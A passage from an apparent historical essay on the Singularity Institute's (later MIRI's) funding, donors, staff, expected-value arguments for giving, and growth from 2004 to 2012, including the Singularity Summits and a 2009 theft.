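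| Mikko Rauhala | single | $1,200 |
| Jason Joachim | $150 a month | $300 |
| David Hansen | $100 a month | $200 |
| Anonymous | single | $200 |
| Michael Wilson | single | $200 |
| Three others | $10 a month each | $60 |
| **All nine** | | **$9,160** |

If the monthly donors paid in both months, Evans gave 76 per cent of the total. At that pace the institute would have received about $55,000 in a year, but only about $13,000 without Evans, roughly half of the old fellowship. The regular gifts, the only part it could plan on, came to $280 a month. More than half of that came from Joachim, who had also made the only pledge.

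The list suggests that the institute had gone from depending on the Atkinses to depending on Evans, though it covers only two months and a single large cheque can distort so short a sample. Evans remained a donor, and MIRI now includes Evans among the ten or so donors who have given it at least $500,000.

The challenge ran from July to October and raised $35,000, according to the Wikipedia article in *Yudkowsky*. That is well above the original maximum of $20,000, so either more matching donors came forward or people gave more than the drive could match. It is unclear from the article which happened, or whether the $35,000 includes the matching money. The figure would be more convincing if the institute's own announcement confirmed it.

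The tax return offers some indirect support. A drive that ended in October, to pay a salary over the following year, would have left most of its money unspent on 31 December, and the institute's surplus for 2004 was $32,446. That is close enough to the drive's total to be consistent with this account, but the surplus could have come from other gifts. Unspent money from the drive would also explain how an institute that was asking for a subsistence salary in May ended the year with a third of its income saved.

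The institute appealed for money again on SL4 in October, which led to a discussion of whether Yudkowsky could get a university to pay him instead. One subscriber thought his lack of a doctorate ruled this out. Jeff Medina replied that the physicist Freeman Dyson had never had one either, that many journals review papers without knowing who wrote them, and that some universities award doctorates for work already published. Failing that, Medina suggested, Yudkowsky could become a doctoral student, since the stipend might leave him better off.

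This was sound financial advice, and following it would also have exposed his work to critics outside his circle. But he would have needed a supervisor willing to take on Friendly AI, of whom there were few in 2004, and he stayed at the institute.

### Why small gifts mattered to the tax authorities

Besides the money, the institute had a legal reason to want gifts of $10 a month. To remain a public charity, an organisation that lives on donations has to pass a public support test, which normally requires at least a third of its support to come from the public. Anything a single donor gives beyond 2 per cent of the charity's total support counts towards the total but not towards the public share. Gifts from close relatives count as coming from one donor, so the Atkinses would have shared a single 2 per cent allowance.

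A charity with one very large donor can still pass the test if it has enough small ones. Suppose a charity receives $200,000 over the test period, half of it from one donor. Only $4,000 of that donor's $100,000, equal to 2 per cent of the charity's total, counts as public support. If the other $100,000 comes from people who each gave less than $4,000, all of it counts. Public support is then $104,000, or 52 per cent of the total, and the charity passes easily.

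If four other donors gave $15,000 each and the small donors gave only $40,000 in total, the public share would be $60,000, or 30 per cent, including $4,000 from each of the five large donors. The charity would fall short of a third despite receiving the same total as before.

Another $10,000 in small gifts would raise its public support to 33.8 per cent, which is enough, but the same amount from the largest donor would lower it to 29 per cent. As a rough rule, a charity needs one dollar in small gifts for every two dollars it accepts from large donors.

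A charity that gets less than a third of its support from the public can still qualify as a public charity if that share is at least 10 per cent and it convinces the IRS that it is set up to attract public support. Below 10 per cent, it becomes a private foundation. Its donors then face tighter limits on what they can deduct, and other foundations have to do more paperwork to give it a grant. These rules would have been a serious handicap for an institute hoping to find a rich patron.

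In the institute's early years, the public support test covered the four years before the year of the return. (Since 2008 it has covered five years, including the year of the return.) This is why the institute wrote in its first return, quoted on Timelines Wiki, that it had no financial history for 1996 to 1999. New charities couldn't pass a test based on years when they didn't exist, so the IRS usually gave them their first five tax years to build up public support. If the institute had this arrangement, its grace period ended with 2004.

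If the nine people on that spring's donor list had supplied all of the institute's support in the same proportions, the 2 per cent rule would have capped the amount counted from six of them, including those who gave only $200. Public support would have been about 13 per cent, above the minimum but far below a third. The real test covered several years and more donors, so the actual percentage may have been quite different.

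The institute explained the rule to its supporters on a web page called "Why Small Donations Matter". Alongside a wider case for giving, the institute explained there that a small donor made it possible for it to accept more from a large one. Yudkowsky (2002) announced in *Major site upgrade at singinst.org* that the page had gone online on 1 October 2002, five weeks before he published his appeal. In a version that a reader quoted in 2011, the institute wrote that it was "running short on public support", so the problem evidently outlasted its poorest years.

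### The first staff

Yudkowsky was the institute's only full-time employee until March 2004, when Tyler Emerson became executive director. Emerson had helped John Smart organise the first Accelerating Change conference at Stanford, and he specialised in nonprofit management, marketing and "relationship fundraising". The institute therefore used its second full-time post to find money and supporters rather than to do research. Hiring a fundraiser first was probably right, because Yudkowsky had been writing the appeals himself and a second researcher would have needed a second fellowship.

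Michael Anissimov, who had volunteered for two years, became advocacy director in April, at first part-time. His job was to speak at conferences and write about the institute's mission for a wider audience. In June, Michael Wilson, a British software engineer, became the second official researcher, as an associate. He was also one of the nine donors on the spring list, having given $200.

Volunteers did much of the remaining work. Christian Rovner had been coordinating them since September 2002. Wikipedia's article described him as full-time but counted Emerson as only the second full-time employee, so Rovner was probably unpaid. The volunteers met in an online chat room every Sunday evening. The May bulletin thanked nine of them by name and credited Rovner with making progress every week for eight weeks.

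The institute relied on volunteers for skills it could not afford to buy. In May 2004 it looked for volunteers to design, write and promote a website about Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, fictional rules that are supposed to stop robots from harming people. The site was timed to the July release of the film *I, Robot* and opened two days before it. The popular technology site Slashdot linked to it.

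Michael Roy Ames, one of the volunteers, set up a Canadian branch in 2004. Canadians who pay tax only in Canada generally get little tax benefit from giving to an American charity, so the branch registered separately with the Canada Revenue Agency and could offer them tax relief on their gifts. It is unclear how much the branch raised.

By August 2005 Anissimov had moved to California and was working full-time, bringing the full-time staff to three. Even at Yudkowsky's old rate of $24,000, three salaries would have cost $72,000 a year. The monthly gifts of spring 2004 would have covered about seventeen days of those salaries each month.

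## What was the case in 2004 for giving to a nonprofit devoted to AI?

The institute told its supporters that a small gift to it would do far more good than the same gift to an ordinary charity. In the May 2004 bulletin, Emerson argued that because intelligence determines how well people solve problems, a safe way of creating more of it would make every humanitarian problem easier to solve, including Alzheimer's disease and AIDS. He called the institute a "rare opportunity for rational philanthropy".

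The detailed case comes from the bulletin's answers to common questions, the institute's website and Yudkowsky's emails. It has six steps:

1. People will become able to create smarter-than-human intelligence.
2. AI will probably reach that point before brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect a brain directly to a computer.
3. A small or medium-sized organisation can do more to advance AI than to advance the other routes.
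4. The outcome for humanity depends on the goals of the first AI that can improve itself.
5. Almost nobody is working on those goals.
6. A small gift to the few people who are can therefore do an unusual amount of good.

The case for giving to a charity depended partly on the claims about AI's goals and about how neglected the work was. Someone who believed only that AI was coming and that small teams could speed it up might just as well have invested in a start-up.

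### AI or better brains

On the web page that Nova copied in April 2004, the institute treated the first step as certain: "We will become capable of technologically creating smarter-than-human intelligence." This has largely come true. AI systems now do some of the hardest intellectual work better than specialists, though they still fail at tasks that many people find easy. They arrived later than Yudkowsky wanted, as his 2000 plan aimed for a superhuman AI by 2010.

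The institute was less sure that AI would come first, which it called its "current best guess". It reasoned that AI was easier to start on than "neuroelectronics", needed fewer resources and offered more benefit from partial success. An unfinished AI might still help a programmer find bugs, while an unfinished brain implant would mostly endanger the person using it. The institute said it would have taken on other projects too if it had had the money.

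In August 1999, Yudkowsky had argued with den Otter, another subscriber to the Extropian list, about uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program. Yudkowsky expected uploading in 2040, based on an analysis by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle that he summarised as "Manhattan Project, one person, 2040". He believed that even this method would destroy the original brain. He also expected dangerous nanotechnology around 2010, so he thought uploading would come far too late to help.

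AI did come first. Surgeons have implanted devices that let paralysed people move a cursor or type by thinking, but no implant has made anyone smarter than everyone else, and nobody has uploaded a person.

### What a small group could afford

The third step has held up least well. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky had estimated what the institute could do as its funding grew. A few hundred thousand dollars would pay for one or two projects, and around $10 million would pay for full-time development teams. With $100 million to $1 billion, the institute "should definitely be able to make it to the Singularity". He also thought that a couple of dozen people could probably get there on much less, given unlimited time. He warned that even the order of magnitude of all these figures was a guess.

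The institute later settled on an estimate near the low end. Its staff guessed, in an interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), that a Friendly AI project could cost several million dollars a year. The companies that now lead the field spend billions of dollars a year on computing, so giving in 2004 to help a small team build the first AGI was a bad bet.

Justin Corwin, who wanted investors for the AI company A2I2, anticipated part of this. In an essay on the economics of AI that he posted to SL4 in December 2004, he doubted that a few people with no money could solve the problem. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can say how hard a problem is without knowing exactly how to solve it. That is fair, but it counts equally against the institute's own estimate that a small organisation would be enough.

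A small group could still hope to influence AI through its ideas, which cost much less than computers. But it couldn't control what people did with those ideas. A reader who became convinced that superhuman AI was possible might decide to build it as fast as he could.

### Would the first AI decide everything?

Yudkowsky's exchange with Corwin also contains the clearest argument from 2004 for the fourth step. He expected that once an AI could improve itself, it would go "FOOM", his word for a sudden leap far beyond human ability. An AI below that threshold might cross it by absorbing the contents of the internet, or by earning a billion dollars, after which the company's directors would buy it a new supercomputer. He therefore thought the programmers would get only one attempt at setting the AI's goals.

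Corwin had expected AI to develop much more slowly, rising through a series of plateaus that started at the level of a simple animal. Companies would use it for decisions too general or too expensive for ordinary software but not complex enough to need a person, and this range would widen at both ends as AI got cheaper and better. He also allowed that rival projects might make the same breakthroughs at about the same time, leaving his company one among many.

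Yudkowsky objected that Corwin had written an essay on the economic potential of AI without mentioning self-improvement. He wrote that there could be "a nice little decade when AI makes money" if AI improved only as fast as people built better computers, but not if it crossed the threshold of self-improvement.

So far, Corwin's forecast has been the better one. Companies have sold AI for years, and several have systems of similar ability. But Yudkowsky was describing what would happen after the threshold, and AI may not have reached it yet, so the fourth step is unresolved.

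In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could pull away from the rest of the world, while Hanson, an economist, expected many projects to advance together as they traded with and learned from each other. If Hanson is right, giving one AI perfect goals would matter much less, because that AI would have to share the world with others. A donor who agreed with him therefore had less reason to pay for one team's design.

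### How empty was the field?

Few people doubted the fifth step. In a statement that Emerson printed in the bulletin, the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg called the institute "one of few organisations" studying how to design an artificial mind's motivations. More than six years later, Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, still gave this as his reason for supporting the institute. In the appeal *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, he said he had found no organisation on his "side of the planet" that took the problem as seriously. When the institute was featured on Philanthroper, a website for one-dollar gifts, it also claimed that nobody else was seriously focused on the problem, according to the LessWrong post *singularity institute featured on philanthroper*.

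This was close to the truth in 2004 but is false now, because universities, governments and the leading AI companies employ safety researchers.

Neglected problems appeal to donors because early donations usually achieve more than later ones. A gift of $20,000 would make no visible difference to a field with thousands of researchers, but at Yudkowsky's old pay of $24,000 a year, it would have funded a second researcher at the institute for ten months and nearly doubled its research.

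But a field can also be empty because nobody knows how to make progress in it. Yudkowsky had no solution to what he considered the hardest part of Friendly AI, and in 2004 no AI was powerful enough to test one on. A second researcher might have found an approach he had missed, or might have spent ten months without making progress either.

### What $20,000 might buy

Supporters measured the value of a gift by its expected value, the average result over all the ways things might turn out. For a gift that slightly changes the chance of a catastrophe, the formula is:

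value of the gift = change in probability × what is at stake

Yudkowsky had made this calculation publicly in October 2000 for the Extropy Institute, the Extropians' nonprofit. A subscriber to its mailing list had questioned his claim that a dollar given to the institute accomplished about a hundred times as much as one given elsewhere. Yudkowsky asked him to suppose that the institute spent $1 million in its whole existence and contributed 0.01% to a successful singularity. With about six billion people alive, that contribution would be worth 600,000 lives, or "six lives for ten dollars". He doubted that the Red Cross could save six more people with another $1,000.

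The same calculation applies to the institute. In 2004 it hoped to raise $20,000 for Yudkowsky's salary, and about 6.4 billion people were alive. If, as an illustration, that money lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a billion, it would save 6.4 expected lives at about $3,100 each.

The one in a billion is invented, and the answer depends almost entirely on it:

| Fall in the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
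| --- | --- | --- |
| One in 500,000 | 12,800 | $1.56 |
| One in a million | 6,400 | $3.13 |
| One in a billion | 6.4 | $3,125 |
| One in a trillion | 0.0064 | $3.1 million |

The top row uses Yudkowsky's rate from 2000, at which $1 million buys one chance in ten thousand. At the bottom, the same gift is two million times less effective. His remark about the Red Cross puts its rate at six lives for $1,000, or about $167 each. To match that, a $20,000 gift would have to lower the chance of extinction by about one in 53 million. Nobody had evidence in 2004 of whether the true figure was above or below this, and nobody has any now, because an effect of that size is far too small to observe. Donors therefore could not have checked the sixth step, though it may still be true.

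The change in probability can also be negative. Samantha Atkins, another subscriber, told Yudkowsky that she hoped he was joking. She was not at all sure that reaching the singularity would save billions of lives rather than destroy them, and she thought the work had to be much broader than a race towards it. Brian Atkins answered that Yudkowsky meant a friendly singularity, and that discussions like theirs were making at least some AI researchers more aware of the problem.

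This reply assumed what she doubted. When Yudkowsky made the calculation, he was still working from ideas about AI that he later concluded would have led to human extinction. Donations that brought such an AI closer would have had enormous negative value, and the formula would not have shown this because he supplied the probability himself.

Donors also had to decide how to combine their doubts about the separate steps. Yudkowsky warned Corwin against counting the same doubt several times, using the example of a biased coin. The arithmetic is simpler with a coin that has a 50 per cent chance of being two-headed and a 50 per cent chance of being fair. The chance of heads on any one toss is 75 per cent. Multiplying three of those chances together gives a 42 per cent chance of three heads in a row, but the right answer is 56 per cent, because a two-headed coin lands heads every time. Similarly,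 a donor who has already allowed for the possibility that AI will never surpass people should not lower the odds for it again at every later step.

If each of the first five steps is 80 per cent likely given that the earlier ones are true, the probability that all five are true is 33 per cent. If each is 50 per cent likely, it is 3 per cent. This tenfold difference is small compared with the uncertainty about what $20,000 could change, though it would be decisive for most charities.

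### Counting people who do not exist yet

Yudkowsky's sum counted only people already alive, while *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) counted those who might live later. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, also chaired the World Transhumanist Association, whose 2004 conference the institute sponsored.

Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If 10 billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once. If each person lives for about a century, or three billion seconds, more than 10¹³ potential lives are lost for every second that settling the supercluster is delayed. The loss is much greater if minds can run on computers. Bostrom used estimates that the energy of one star could power 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain needs at most about 10¹⁷. With those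 figures, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ lives every century.

Bostrom stressed that these numbers need only be huge, not exact. His conclusion also depends on the moral assumptions that the future lives would be worth living, that a person's welfare doesn't count for less because many others are happy too, and that a good life far in the future counts about as much as one today.

The paper *Astronomical Waste* did not recommend any charity, but readers took it as advice on where to give. In a blog post of the same name, Peter (2007), a stock-market investor, summarised it as an argument that philanthropy should go mainly towards preventing the extinction of intelligent life.

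Bostrom's numbers make the formula much more favourable to the institute but much less useful for choosing where to give. If $20,000 lowers the chance of extinction by only one in a trillion, the worst row of the table, it still saves 100 billion expected lives when 10²³ lives are at stake. But the same is true of any other gift that someone can argue has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, including a gift to a rival with the opposite plan. All of these gifts then rank above every ordinary charity, and the formula gives no way to choose among them. GiveWell later refused to recommend gifts on such tiny probabilities alone. A donor needed some reason besides the number of future people to think that this institute in particular would lower the risk.

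### Faster or safer

Bostrom argued that losing 10¹³ potential lives for every second of delay in settling space is a reason to put safety first, even though it may seem a reason to rush. Galaxies last for billions of years, while action now might bring the settling of space forward by only years or decades. If the future could last a billion years, reducing the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth one per cent of that time. He concluded that such a reduction would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

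According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *astronomical waste*, people who use Bostrom's phrase usually mean the loss from extinction rather than the loss from delay.

Bostrom gave a different answer for people who hold a "person-affecting" view, on which our duties are mainly to those who exist now or will exist whatever we do. For them, extinction is bad because it would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each living person, a harm comparable to those of poverty, hunger and disease. But Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to give less than about a 1 per cent chance that some people now alive will live to enjoy the settling of space. If they might, and if much longer lives and greater mental powers would be enormously good for them, speed matters a great deal, because anyone who dies of old age first will miss it. Someone with this view therefore has to weigh the deaths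 that delay would allow against the risk that moving too fast would kill people.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 that bringing the singularity forward by four days would also save six lives for every ten dollars, since about 150,000 people die each day. At that death rate, about 55 million people would die during a year's delay, or 0.9 per cent of the six billion then alive. By this rough calculation, a year spent on safety would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of extinction by at least 0.9 percentage points. Bostrom would have accepted millions of years of delay for the same reduction.

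In May 2004 the institute's policy was not to start building AI until the theory was ready, which fits Bostrom's reasoning better than Yudkowsky's earlier calculation. The policy had little downside by either standard, because it delayed only the institute's own AI, and a project with two team members was unlikely to have finished first.

The institute had not made the same choice in its appeals, however. In one sentence of the bulletin, it advised both accelerating AI and protecting the singularity by working on Friendly AI. On the page that Nova copied, it described itself as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". The 2004 drive was for Yudkowsky's work on the theory of Friendliness, so a donor who cared about safety could reasonably give to it. But the same small staff was also finishing the design of a seed AI, and any progress on that design would help bring the danger closer.

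The institute listed AI seeming "more easily accelerable" among its reasons for choosing it. This was bad for safety, because a small careless group would be able to speed up AI as easily as a careful one.

### Why not a company?

In the Plan, Yudkowsky imagined a separate company, jokingly named Crimson Headgear, that would sell support for the Flare programming language and make some of his allies rich. But he wanted the institute itself to be a charity, and gave three reasons for avoiding venture capital.

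He put the chance that a start-up would fail at 90 per cent, and he thought that by the time a successful one had gone public and could begin the "real" project, the planet would probably have "fried". He expected investors to insist on keeping the software secret, which would give him ten paid programmers instead of one paid programmer and a thousand volunteers. He also doubted that any investor, whatever the likely return, would accept a project whose purpose was "to bring about the end of the human condition" and whose profits were a side effect.

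By 2004 the argument about volunteers no longer applied, because the institute had given up open-source development in September 2000. The argument about purpose had become stronger. Yudkowsky told Corwin that arguing with people changes what you think about, even when they ask the wrong questions. Investors would ask whether AI could make money, not whether humanity would survive it. Someone who spent his days answering them would develop clever arguments that AI was commercially viable, come to believe them, and "lose track of the one most important thing". He could not add safety afterwards, because by then he would already have a plan and could only make excuses for it.

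Corwin's essay was good evidence for this. He set safety aside as unhelpful in "this kind of planning". He was honest about the money, though, and wrote that he could invent stories in which AI earned a fortune but that this would be intellectually dishonest. Yudkowsky approved, and said he was sorry that rationalists "must be penalized for knowing what constitutes a lie".

Yudkowsky knew that donors ask questions too. He distinguished money that he could spend wherever it would do the most good from money tied to a particular project, which was what foundations mostly offered. He preferred individual donors because they were more likely to give without conditions. If no foundation would pay for general AI, he was prepared as a last resort to build an AI that taught children mathematics, though he expected this to divert talent and make failure considerably more likely.

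He also described a "nightmare scenario" in which the seed AI was almost ready and the board consisted of donors who had thought the singularity "sounded cool". The donors would lose their nevre or start demanding changes to the design. His remedy was to let the engineers leave with the code, which was easy to promise while the code was public. Once the institute decided to work in private, its engineers had much less protection from its donors. By then, an outsider might also have wanted a board that could stop the engineers.

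Yudkowsky predicted that Corwin's essay would raise "not much" for A2I2. He may have been right about that, but investors eventually put more money into AI than any charity could, and companies built the leading systems. His worry about which questions investors would ask has held up better than his preference for building AI at a charity.

### Why not a university?

Theory was better suited to a charity, but a university would also have suited it. The institute's October 2004 appeal on SL4 was titled "Donate Today and Tomorrow". The institute was probably asking every "in-principle supporter" to become a regular donor, as it had in its May bulletin. The appeal set off the argument between Robin Lee Powell and Jeff Medina over whether Yudkowsky could find academic support without a doctorate.

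Besides pointing to anonymous review, Medina argued that even journals that showed reviewers the authors' names would not reject good work because its author lacked a degree. For a research post, Medina added, a record of good research mattered more than any particular degree. If Yudkowsky did decide to take a doctorate, he could avoid two years of American coursework by studying abroad and spending the whole time on research.

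Medina's example of Freeman Dyson was less helpful than it looked. Cornell made Dyson a professor after he had shown that two rival theories of how light and matter interact were equivalent. Other physicists could check that result, and Yudkowsky had nothing comparable. Dyson then spent most of his career at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, a private research institute that a wealthy family had founded. Yudkowsky was trying to build something closer to that institute than to a university.

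Yudkowsky complained that academics had "a limited supply of daring". He thought a professor who had used it up by suggesting that AI might equal people within thirty years could not also consider that it might soon surpass them, or that humanity was in imminent danger. This was a much better reason for not letting professors choose his research topic than for not sending them papers. Papers would have helped his donors, because hardly any of them could judge a theory of Friendly AI, and a few favourable reviews from strangers would have given them some evidence that the change in probability was greater than zero.

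*Astronomical Waste* shows that universities were not closed to the subject. Bostrom published it in *Utilitas*, a journal of moral philosophy, while the British Academy paid him as a postdoctoral researcher. He had a doctorate, and a case for reducing existential risk was easier to publish than a design for a mind. But the paper discussed the singularity, simulated minds and 10³⁸ future lives, and a respectable journal still printed it the year before Powell and Medina had their argument.

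## How did the institute grow between 2005 and 2012?

In February 2005 the institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, and by the end of the year it had a donor who had become very rich from technology companies there. Its annual spending grew from under $67,600 in 2004 to $1.3 million in 2012, but it still did not hire a team to build an AI. Most of its effort in these years went into conferences, essays and training, which it hoped would attract the donors and researchers it lacked.

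### The new donors

Peter Thiel, who had co-founded PayPal and made the first outside investment in Facebook, led a matching challenge from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006. The limit was $100,000, nearly twice what the institute would have received in a year at its spring 2004 pace. Timelines Wiki records the drive as a success. Thiel joined the institute's board of advisors six days before the challenge closed. The Atkinses and a few others had already supported Yudkowsky for five years by then, so Gizmodo's later description of Thiel as at least partly responsible for Yudkowsky's career is fair only for the period that followed.

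In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. These gifts, $323,000 in total, made up most of that year's donations, according to *SIAI*. Large gifts were awkward for a public charity because only a small part of each counted as public support. Matching challenges helped by giving small donors a reason to give whenever a large donor did.

The institute kept running a surplus every year until 2010, except in 2008, when it seems to have spent some of what it had saved in 2007. Its tax returns give these figures for the last four years of the period:

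| Year | Gifts | Programmes | Sale of assets | Total income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | $432,139 | $194,686 | unknown | at least $626,825 | unknown | about $169,600 |
| 2010 | $756,002 | $158,891 | $0 | $914,898 | $644,669 | $439,831 |
| 2011 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $0 | $946,356 | $955,744 | $430,443 |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $332,324 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 | $752,290 |

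The rows from 2010 on are from ProPublica, and the 2009 balance is the 2010 balance minus that year's surplus. The institute had small reserves, enough to cover about three months of the next year's spending at the end of 2009 and about four months at the end of 2011. Without the sale of assets, it would have spent about $12,000 more than it took in during 2012.

The staff were better paid than before. Officers' pay jumped in 2006, when Yudkowsky first drew a salary, and then fell for several years while donations rose. His own salary rose by 20 per cent in 2008. The return for 2009 shows his pay as about $95,000, but he explained that the payroll company had counted his January 2010 pay in 2009. If the figure covers thirteen months, he was earning about $88,000 a year, nearly four times his old fellowship, which had also included free housing in Georgia.

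### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn, the Skype engineer, became the institute's other leading backer. Its staff told GiveWell in 2011 that before donating, he had spent several days searching the Bay Area for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and had not found one.

Few donors check a charity's reasoning, so this deserves some weight. But the story comes from the institute, which did not say whom he asked. And someone who can't refute the claim that AI is dangerous may still not know whether a particular group can make it safer. Tallinn's own explanation, in *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, was that machines would replace people as the most intelligent species this century, and that "we have only one shot at getting the transition right".

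He and Edwin Evans, the main donor of spring 2004, matched other people's gifts up to $125,000 between 21 December 2010 and 20 January 2011. If donors used the whole match, it equaled about a fifth of the institute's gift income in 2011.

By then, the drive's small donors included readers of the website LessWrong, who announced their gifts under the appeal. These included a cheque for $13,200, $500 from someone in India who said it really pinched, and $100 from "a poor college student". One man gave $2,700, his whole current bank balance, and later gave another $850.

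His gift started an argument about whether emptying your account for charity was rational for someone with a steady job but no other savings. One reader supposed that the donation was worth 27 units of value and that losing the job while broke would cost 300, with a 3 per cent chance of it happening:

0.97 × 27 − 0.03 × 300 = 17.19

Keeping the money scored less than 1 on the same scale, so he thought the donor should give. Another reader replied that most people would rate eviction and ruined credit as far worse than that, and that anyone who saved an emergency fund first could give nearly as much in the long run. The second reader was right about the numbers, since the first had simply chosen them. But the donor had stocks, bonds and a good credit line, so his risk was small.

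By the winter of 2012 the institute no longer needed one or two rich people to back each fundraising drive. Eight donors, including Evans and Zahra, together put up $115,000. A programmer wrote that he had given $20,000, on top of $110,000 earlier in the year. His $130,000 was 13 per cent of all gifts for 2012, whereas Evans had given about three-quarters of the money on the spring 2004 donor list. The institute still depended on large gifts, but it could have survived the loss of any one donor known from the winter drive.

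### What Thiel thought he was paying for

In January 2023 Thiel told the Oxford Union that he remembered the institute pushing "a sort of accelerationist utopian technology". He said people knew that a machine as smart as a human might be dangerous, but they expected to make it friendly by working hard, and meanwhile they wanted to go faster and be "a little bit careful". The blog post *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes the passage.

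When he got back in touch with these people around 2015, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as hard. The institute now reminded him of an "escapist Burning Man camp", and he felt it had gone "from transhumanism to Luddite". He took as proof an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky announced a "Death with Dignity" strategy, arguing that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem and could at best fail with slightly more dignity.

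Thiel has since become harsher. In a private lecture series in San Francisco in 2025, he described the modern Antichrist as a "Luddite who wants to stop all science" and gave Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples, according to Fortune (2026). He repeated the lectures near the Vatican in March 2026, according to a later Fortune article (2026).

His memory of what he paid for is half right. When he began giving, the institute's official purpose was still to create a self-improving AI, and in 2004 it had advised its supporters to accelerate AI. In May 2007 it changed the purpose to "developing" a safe, stable and self-modifying AGI, which still meant building one. But about nineteen months before his first challenge, it had also adopted a policy of not starting until the theory of safety was ready. "A little bit careful" is a poor description of that policy. MIRI wants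 to stop AI development until someone has solved alignment, and Yudkowsky has not asked anyone to stop all science.

Thiel may have paid less attention to the policy because the institute was a small part of what he supported. Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*, an interview with him at one of the institute's conferences, mentions that in 2006 he pledged a $3.5 million matching grant for research against ageing, 28 times what he gave the institute in 2007. He also broke with the institute's circle later than the change he complains of might suggest. When Michael Vassar, the institute's president, left in 2012 to co-found the medical research company MetaMed, Thiel put $500,000 into the company.

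### The theft

In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey (later Amy Willey Labenz), discovered that someone had been stealing from the institute. She had started doing administrative work there in September and noticed discrepancies in the accounts that the staff had missed. The institute reported a theft of $118,803 and blamed a former contractor.

The theft took about two-fifths of the institute's savings, which would otherwise have been about $288,000 at the end of the year. An intern discovered it within three months of arriving, which suggests that nobody had been regularly checking the accounts. Tyler Emerson had left early that year after almost five years as executive director, during which the institute had grown from a few monthly donors to a budget of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

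The institute promoted Willey to chief compliance officer in December, responsible for its finances and legal obligations, and to chief operating officer the following April. It also went to court and, according to Timelines Wiki, eventually recovered some of the money, though the amount is unclear.

MIRI lists an independent accountant's review for each year from 2012 and an audit for each year from 2016. In a review, the accountant mainly asks questions and looks for figures that don't make sense, while an auditor also tests the records against evidence such as bank statements. The theft may have prompted the reviews, but they began more than two years later, under a new executive director who was reorganising the institute anyway.

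Donors do not seem to have held the theft against the institute. Donations were 75 per cent higher in 2010 than in 2009, and *SIAI* reported the theft prominently, though its writer still decided to give.

### The Singularity Summits

The institute spent its new money most visibly on an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. It started the summit with Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose book *The Singularity Is Near* had popularised the idea of accelerating technological change. The first summit was a one-day event at Stanford on 13 May 2006, and the next six took place in San Francisco, San Jose and New York.

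The institute wanted the Summits to make its subject respectable. People might take superhuman AI more seriously if they heard about it from a well-known scientist on stage rather than on a mailing list, and researchers privately interested in it might become less afraid to admit it. The conferences also introduced potential donors to the staff and to each other.

The Singularity Summits attracted well-known speakers. In 2012 they included the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker and Google's director of research, Peter Norvig. Norvig had also spoken in 2007. The third edition of the standard AI textbook, which he wrote with Stuart Russell and published in 2009, was the first to mention Friendly AI and Yudkowsky. He may have known of Yudkowsky's work anyway, so the mention can't be credited entirely to the Summit. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were about to found the AI laboratory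 DeepMind, spoke in 2010.

The Summits were expensive at first. Admission was free in 2006 and 2007, and the second Summit cost $101,577, more than Cartmell had given that year. The institute began to charge for tickets and look for sponsors in 2008, and the 2010 Summit, which had 22 speakers and more than 600 attendees, brought in more than it cost.

It is unclear how the 2010 Summit made its surplus. According to *SIAI*, the conference's costs had risen every year, and income from tickets and sponsors had risen with them. But the institute's programme income was lower in 2010 than in 2009, so the Summit may have cost less that year. Holding it in San Francisco, near the institute's offices, was probably cheaper for the staff than travelling to New York, as they had in 2009. Willey had also taken over as executive producer.

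On 6 December 2012 Singularity University, a Californian organisation that teaches about fast-changing technologies, announced that it was buying the Summit. As part of the sale, the institute agreed to change its name and became MIRI. It reported $332,324 from the sale of assets in its 2012 return and $365,806 in its 2013 return, without naming the assets. If both sums were for the Summit, the price was about $698,000, more than twice what the three large donors had given in 2007.

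In its winter appeal, the Singularity Institute (2012) told supporters that most of the money from the Summit was going into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team. The Summit had competed with research for the staff's time, but it also paid for some of that research.

### Why Yudkowsky wrote about rationality

Yudkowsky had come to think that the institute mainly lacked people who could think clearly about a strange subject. Since at least April 2003, he had wanted to write a book on rationality to attract talent, and he published several essays before any of the book appeared. *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayesian Reasoning* (2003) taught the rule for changing a belief in light of new evidence.

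The rule is easy to state, but people often get it wrong. Suppose 1 per cent of people have a disease, and a test detects it in 80 per cent of them but also gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 8 of them test positive, as do 99 of the 990 healthy people. A person who tests positive therefore has an 8 in 107 chance of being ill, or about 7 per cent, though many people would guess close to 80.

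The economist Robin Hanson started the blog *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006, and Yudkowsky did most of his writing there for the next two years. His long series of posts, known as the Sequences, covered evidence, self-deception, the nature of knowledge, and AI. It included his autobiographical essays from 2008, which explained how he had been wrong about AI. In February 2009 he set up LessWrong, a community blog where readers could publish posts and vote on others', and he finished the Sequences that April.

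He argued in 2009 that some causes need supporters who are "a bit more moved by inconvenient cold facts" than usual, and that Friendly AI was an extreme case. So "after years of bogging down" he had turned to "the job of creating rationalists". He put off the original problem to develop people who might solve it or fund the work.

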